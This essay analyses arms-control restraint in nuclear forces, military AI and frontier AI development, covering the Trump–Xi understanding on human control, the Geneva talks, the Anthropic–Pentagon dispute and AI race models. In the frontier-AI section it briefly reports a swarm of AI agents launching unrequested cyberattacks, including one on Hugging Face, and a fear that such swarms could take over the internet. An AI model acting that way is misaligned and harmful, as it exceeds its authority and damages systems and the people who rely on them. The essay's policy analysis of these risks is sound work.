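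A hypothetical American attack shows why China is more exposed than Russia. Suppose a surprise strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's warheads, and the United States has enough interceptors to stop 60 of those that remain. If China starts with 600 warheads, it has 60 left and none gets through. If Russia starts with 1,550, 95 get through. If China built up to 1,000, 40 would get through. American officials may have no intention of launching such an attack, and the interceptors may never work this well, but Chinese planners have to decide now what they will need in the 2030s. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, but Trump has shown no interest in doing so.

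All three countries are also replacing their older weapons, which Bidgood and Revill think makes this a bad time for nuclear restraint. The American programme includes new submarines, land-based missiles and bombers and will cost about $1 trillion over the next decade. It makes cuts politically difficult, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to avoid expansion. Michael Elliott, who represented the military's top officers in the New START talks, told CFR that the Pentagon does not want anything to compete with the replacement programme. New submarines can carry the same number of warheads as old ones, so a limit on numbers would not require any country to cancel its programme.

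Verification has deteriorated badly. Before the pandemic, American and Russian inspectors made 18 visits a year under New START, but the visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. Elliott expects intelligence estimates to become less precise without inspections, and commanders who are unsure what they face to "probably ask for more stuff".

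Trump told Fox News that he would accept inspections in all three countries, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* (2026). China has never opened its nuclear forces to foreign inspectors, and it would have more to lose than the others if inspectors revealed where its weapons were. The Federation of American Scientists favours a system in which countries cooperate to make their launchers easier to count from space. That might suit silos and bombers, but it would be harder to accept for mobile missiles, which are meant to be difficult to find.

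American politicians are divided over nuclear restraint. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. In 2023 Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee called the last extension of New START "naive", and a bipartisan commission recommended options for a larger arsenal. Democrats in both chambers have since introduced resolutions asking the president not to increase deployed weapons. A president could announce a freeze without Senate approval, but the next president could end it just as easily. Trump told Reuters that it is hard "psychologically" for a leader with 4,000 weapons to give up half. Budget cuts at the State Department and other agencies have also left fewer people to prepare an arms control offer.

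Russia will not separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. When it suspended New START in 2023, it said it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. Two days before the treaty expired, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia needed to see "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards it before talks on strategic weapons. Trump has also suggested that such talks might have to wait until the war ends. European governments fear that he will make concessions over Ukraine to get an arms agreement. China similarly links arms control to Taiwan, and suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

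During the Cold War, the superpowers often negotiated about nuclear weapons even while they quarrelled about other issues. That habit has ended, which makes a treaty less likely in the near future but is less of an obstacle to steps that a government can take without negotiating.

### What one or two powers could start

The United States and Russia could declare a freeze almost immediately, each announcing that it will stay within New START's old limits as long as the other does. Lavrov has already said this for Russia, and the United States has yet to do the same. The freeze would remove no warheads, but it would prevent an arms race in which the United States tries to match both Russia and China. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes that all five permanent members of the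 Security Council freeze their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

Kimball's version would require much more of China than of the others, since China would have to stop in the middle of its build-up. Waiting for China to agree would also give Washington and Moscow an excuse to do nothing. It makes more sense for the two to freeze first and invite China to join later. As with Putin's offer, Russia could end the freeze when the United States puts interceptors in orbit. American officials would also have to rely on intelligence to check how many warheads Russian missiles carry.

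ECFR suggests a voluntary cap of 700 deployed launchers, which China might find easier to accept. The proposal builds on the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's observation that China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it puts a missile in every launcher it has. The three countries would have the same ceiling, so China would not have to accept a lower rank, and launchers are much easier to count than warheads.

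A cap that China is unlikely to reach would hardly restrain it. A country with 700 launchers carrying an average of three warheads each would have 2,100 warheads. Governments could also put more warheads on each missile or build systems outside the cap, just as navies turned to large cruisers after 1922. Still, with a ceiling in place, American planners would know the largest number of Chinese launchers they had to prepare for, which would weaken the argument for building against a worst case. ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

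Launch notification is a more modest step, in which a government tells others before it tests a long-range missile so that nobody mistakes the test for an attack. The United States and Russia have an agreement to do this, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China do not. China still gave the United States advance notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Without waiting for an agreement, the United States could start sending China the same notices it sends Russia and ask China to give notice routinely.

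ECFR also suggests that China set up an equivalent of the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that the US military's heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. Notices and centres would be useful in a crisis and fit the dialogue on nuclear risks that the three presidents have already promised, though they do not reduce any arsenal.

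If the United States cut its arsenal first, that would be the boldest of these steps and the only one to reduce weapons directly. The warheads in storage are the obvious candidates. Unlike the artillery shells that George H. W. Bush gave up in 1991, they have a clear military use, because the United States could quickly add them to its deployed force. A government that wanted superiority over Russia and China together would keep them. Dismantling a large share would therefore be fairly good evidence that the United States was not seeking such superiority, and more persuasive than another statement that nobody can win a nuclear war.

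The same fact explains why Trump finds the idea hard to accept. If the United States destroyed its reserve and Russia did not, Russia could add warheads and the United States would struggle to respond. American allies would worry too, especially if Washington did not tell them before announcing the cut. China might welcome the reduction and keep building, as it did while the American arsenal shrank after the Cold War.

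A smaller first step would limit these risks. The United States could retire 200 stored warheads, about a tenth of its reserve, and announce that it would retire another 200 each year up to the 2,000 that Trump mentioned. The later cuts could depend on whether China stopped adding silos and missile submarines, which satellites can observe, and on whether Russia stayed within the old limits. This combines Osgood's plan, in which the first step is unconditional, with the conditional offers that worked more often during the Cold War. If neither country had responded after a year, the United States would still have some 3,500 warheads and would know whether the question Trump attributed to China was serious.

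## Human control over military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed artificial intelligence in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government has published the terms.

Until then, diplomats had mostly treated nuclear decisions and autonomous weapons as separate subjects. A leader gives up almost nothing by promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the United States, Britain, France and China have all made that promise. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are much harder to limit because armies increasingly want them. No treaty specifically restricts them.

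### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

China made a matching statement six months later. At a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA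 Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Russia had made no matching statement by then.

Three nuclear powers made the promise first and invited their rivals to follow, and one rival did. But none of the four gave up anything it was known to want. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders, left the final step to officers in a bunker, according to people who worked on it. By Kydd's standard, the promise is therefore a very weak signal.

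The Lima wording is also narrower than the three powers' 2022 promise, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Under the Lima statement, software could check such a warning instead. If it wrongly confirmed the warning and recommended a response, a human would still make the decision, but would have only a few minutes to question the recommendation.

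Nobody can check either promise, since no nuclear power opens its command posts to foreigners. As with the unverified ban on biological weapons, how much this matters depends on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. A government that secretly let a computer launch its missiles would mainly increase the risk of an accidental war that would destroy it too, so it would have good reason to keep the promise even without inspections.

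### What Trump and Xi agreed

Bessent described the new understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the two presidents met. He stated at least two different rules, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

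The first rule would require a person to take part whenever software proposed a strike. A president who ordered an invasion would already have met the second rule, and every drone in the invasion could then choose its own targets.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The written declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued in Shenzhen did not cover military AI. The Lima statement was only one sentence long, but the US and Chinese governments both put it in writing.

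TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Neither has said which operations count as major or how much a person must do to be "involved".

The war with Iran shows that human involvement in targeting can mean very different levels of scrutiny. The US military used a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. If ten officers had worked around the clock to review them, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That may be plenty for a missile base that analysts have watched for years but far too little for a building that the software has just found,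 even though a human would be involved in both cases.

The two governments could settle much of this without inspections. They could publish the same text, define what counts as a major operation, and say whether a person must approve each target or only the operation as a whole. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could do this.

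### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency.

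None of this is a ban. Campaigners want a requirement for "meaningful human control", which they consider much stronger. A commander can arguably exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment by choosing the area and type of target at launch, long before the weapon finds anything to attack.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

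In April the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human starts each action, but the doctrine describes future systems in which AI would do so while a human monitors it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

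In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption of drones and robots. Its organisers want it operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Many of its machines may have human operators, since a drone need not be autonomous. But the Pentagon is building a large organisation to promote these weapons before it has published the rules for them.

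### Declarations without the great powers

The United States tried to spread its own approach in February 2023 with a nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but American officials removed that passage before other countries endorsed the declaration in November.

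Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine. Several of these make advanced drones. China, Russia and India did not endorse it. The Pentagon already followed most of its provisions, so the United States gave up little, as it had with its pledge on anti-satellite tests.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague the same month. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted fewer endorsements than the first two, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

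| Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The count for A Coruña comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026); RSIS had counted 40 earlier. Only about a third of the countries attending signed at the time. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the Spanish list. The list includes Ukraine but not Poland or the three Baltic states, which had all endorsed the American declaration.

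American leadership on human control over military AI lasted about three years and depended on who was president. Most of the states that signed in A Coruña were continuing a policy that the United States had encouraged and then dropped.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In December 2021 a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States instead proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but few others supported the idea.

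By 2026 the majority was larger. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations. A group of government experts in Geneva had also agreed on elements of a possible text, though only after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day of their September session. According to IANS, which relays the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, the two delegations removed:

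- a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified before an attack;
- wording that weapons should work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- references to ethics, and to the design and development of the weapons;
- references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out how a system chose a target and who was responsible.

The remaining text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the laws of war.

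The convention's review conference met for five days that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 states supported binding rules. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Campaigners said the mandate had been watered down.

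Most accounts blame Russia and the United States, though not equally. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. But Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents.

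The Guardian reported that six American allies, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, preferred a non-binding agreement to a treaty. Russia's obstruction meant they did not have to oppose a treaty as openly, but some might have done so if Russia had given way.

China was open to a new protocol, but its definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons was narrow. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, Chinese diplomats described them as lethal systems that operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be switched off once started, strike indiscriminately, and can evolve beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that finds and kills people by itself but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. China has also said that it wants to ban the use of these weapons, without mentioning their development.

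The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested using the UN General Assembly. Such a treaty would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, much as the nuclear ban began without any nuclear-armed state. It could still restrict its members more than the nuclear ban does, because dozens of countries can afford armed drones and the software to guide them, and a country like Brazil or Turkey would be giving up weapons it could build.

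### Why restraint is hard to see

A weapon's autonomy is much harder for other countries to observe than battleships or the debris from a destroyed satellite, because it lies in software. One setting can determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval before it attacks, with no change to its camera or computer. A country could change that setting after an inspection, so an inspector could not say how the drone would behave later.

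Battlefield evidence doesn't settle the question either. Public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes in a later article. Wreckage may contain a chip that can recognise targets, but it will seldom show whether a person approved the attack.

The usual ways of making restraint convincing don't work for human control over military AI. A government could invite foreign officers to watch its operators approve every strike, but a government that meant to remove the operators in wartime could stage the same demonstration. The restraint is also easy to undo, since an army could update the software on thousands of drones in a day, whereas rebuilding a scrapped warship takes years.

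One partial remedy, which the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013, is for each weapon to keep a protected record of its attacks, including the human decision to fire. The owner would keep the record secret but deposit a code computed from it. An altered record would no longer match the code, so investigators could request the record of a suspicious attack and check whether anyone had changed it. A state could still use undeclared weapons or refuse to cooperate. The references to traceability that Russia and the United States removed in September would have given a future treaty a basis for requiring such records.

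Rules about a weapon's effects may be easier to enforce than rules about its software, because outsiders can often tell whether a drone hit a tank or a person even if they cannot tell whether a human or software chose the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

### What Ukraine does to incentives

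Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to an operator, and both armies have become good at jamming those links. This makes a drone that can finish its attack without the link more valuable. Suppose a drone costs $500 and only two out of ten get through the jamming, so each hit costs $2,500. If software that steers the last part of the flight adds $200 to the price but lets five out of ten get through, each hit costs $1,400. An army that refused the software on principle would pay almost twice as much for each hit, and its soldiers would be exposed for longer.

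Software that lets a drone follow a target by itself can leave the choice of target to a person. But its makers have already solved part of the problem of letting the drone choose one.

In September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, called for a "new Manhattan Project" to build an army of robots that would eventually replace Ukraine's infantry, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026). He wants Ukraine to build this army before Russia, whose larger industry can quickly copy new weapons and mass-produce them. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August, 3.3 times as many as in January.

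Ukraine faces something close to a prisoner's dilemma, because it expects Russia to exploit any advantage. Yet it signed the A Coruña document and told the Geneva conference that it was open to a new protocol. Restraint by Ukraine alone would not help it, but a rule that also bound Russia would, because Ukraine has the smaller army.

MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced the new command, saying that it showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Other armies are also learning from the war, and each improvement they make increases the military advantage a state would give up by promising restraint.

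It isn't too late to make such a promise. Nearly all the ground robots in use in Ukraine still have a human at the controls, and activists in Geneva told the Associated Press that armed drones which pick their own targets had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread (Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. An early ban on autonomous weapons would face much stronger military demand.

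### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some of the pressure for restraint in the United States has come from a supplier, Anthropic, which provides AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

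The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

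Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not say so explicitly, but after the Anthropic dispute few suppliers will want to challenge that interpretation.

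The government has a serious argument. Voters can't remove a software company as they can a president, and no army wants a supplier to switch off its equipment during a war. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

A contract that rules out one use is different from a hidden off switch, because the Pentagon could have insisted on full control of the software and still agreed not to use it in fully autonomous weapons. Officials objected to a company setting any terms, so the refusal doesn't prove that the Pentagon intends to build such weapons with Claude. But an agreed limit would have been useful evidence for other governments, because Anthropic would have had its own reasons to object to a breach and American courts might have heard the case. China has no comparable way to check what Trump told Xi.

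The dispute also shows that one supplier can achieve little alone. The memorandum directs agencies to buy from several AI companies, so if one refuses a task, the military can turn to another.

### The military case and the replies

The main military argument for autonomy is speed. If one side's weapons react in milliseconds and the other's wait for a person, the slower side may lose before its operators can respond. This argument is convincing for defence against incoming missiles, and navies have used automatic guns for that purpose since the 1980s. It is much less convincing for attacks on people and buildings, where a delay of a few minutes rarely decides a war. If both sides automate their forces, a misread radar signal could start a battle before either government knew about it, so even rivals have a shared reason to slow down.

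Supporters also say that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Trump's memorandum claims that competitors already use autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Since nobody can verify restraint, a state that gave up all autonomous weapons would be taking a real risk. It could not rely on nuclear deterrence instead, as Nixon could in 1969, because a threat of nuclear war over a swarm of drones would not be credible. This is the strongest reason not to expect a great power to renounce all autonomous weapons. It applies less to a limited rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An army that followed such a ban could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, missiles and other drones, so it would lose much less if its enemy cheated.

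A third argument is that machines might kill fewer civilians because they don't panic or seek revenge. In early 2026 a strike on a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent such mistakes, for example by automatically checking targets against public maps. They may well be right, but in their example the software alerts a human, who then looks again, so it supports better tools without giving a reason to remove the person. The new targeting doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

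Some governments think that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But those laws do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it, so two armies could each claim to obey the law even if one reviewed every target and the other reviewed none. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that governments also do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

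The argument for restraint most likely to appeal to a great power is that cheap weapons would help its weaker opponents, an argument that also helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons. The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. The United States has spent heavily on aircraft, ships and trained soldiers, so it has more to lose than most countries if killing people at a distance becomes cheap. The comparison is limited because Nixon acted before other countries had copied the weapon, whereas armed drones are already widespread. However, the software that would let drones find and attack people without an operator has not yet spread as far.

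## Slowing the development of frontier AI

Slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, is a broader kind of restraint than human control over weapons, which limits how armies use AI. It would give researchers longer to make the models safe. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown, and one company, Anthropic, delayed training a new model. The American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks, but neither agreed to slow down.

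### Why the limit is on speed

The United States could shrink its navy in 1922 by scrapping ships it owned. Scrapping an AI model is less reliable because the model is a file that its owner can easily copy. The same model may also help one person write software and another break into a network. Supporters of a slowdown worry most that companies will soon build much more capable models without knowing how to control them. Deleting today's models would do little to prevent that, so these supporters want to limit how fast models improve. The closest earlier parallel to such a limit is a halt to nuclear testing.

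Speed has become a more urgent concern because companies now use AI to do AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, progress can accelerate (recursive self-improvement). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. But Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge the estimate, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

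In the arms control cases, governments owned the weapons. Private companies build frontier AI in the United States, so a president who wants to slow its development needs either the legal power to order a slowdown or the companies' consent. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

### A model of the incentive to cut corners

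*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

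Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams have chosen safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *x*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1.

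If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. A leader that is ahead by Δ can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With μ set at 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
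| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only the direction of the changes is informative. In these examples the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and more information. But teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. They can't prove that they are being careful or make a promise that others can check, so the effect of information may not count against the openness on which arms control usually depends.

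*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperation and the harm from an accident, and have little to gain from cheating or lose from being cheated. Some of this is the logic of the assurance game. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which developers who ignore safety win if a decisive lead is easy to reach, which makes regulation useful. In a longer race, the same rules may not help.

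### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In late July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

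Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He was worried by recursive self-improvement and by a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

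1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI, so the two rivals' commitments are reciprocal unilateral measures. In practice, both companies have given evaluators less than full access to protect their intellectual property, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they could check whether companies keep a later promise to slow down.

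Amodei explains the spread of restraint between companies as a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. This mechanism seems plausible among companies competing for the same researchers, but it is less likely to influence Chinese companies, which mostly recruit elsewhere.

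Others objected to letting Anthropic set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf did not want to trust him with so much power. According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, Donald Trump rejected the warning itself, saying that the dangers "won't happen" and that the United States must keep its lead over China.

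On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend), and said he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

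Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or the new one, but concludes that the delay is probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is still fairly weak evidence of a willingness to sacrifice, because any company in the lead would want to stop rivals from stealing its next model.

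### What a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay with its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks this slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues. The group expects more from waiting periods and from limits on computing power:

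| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| Letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make models more capable | About a year until very rapid, AI-driven progress |

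Amodei wants the law to require the wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock ran the same model and found that a 60-day wait postpones the point when AI far surpasses humans by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but his waiting period would add less than that. All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, so they do not independently confirm one another.

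*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) provides the estimate for a 15 per cent cap. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers and study safety, so they would lose less under a cap than by switching the chips off.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out other rules that the United States could adopt alone. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. To stop companies relabelling other work as safety research, auditors would make them publish nearly all its code and results. Another rule would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.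 But nobody can measure such a risk precisely, and a company that stayed at the ceiling would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

### Talks without a slowdown

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November. Ben Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel could help in an emergency but would not limit what either country builds.

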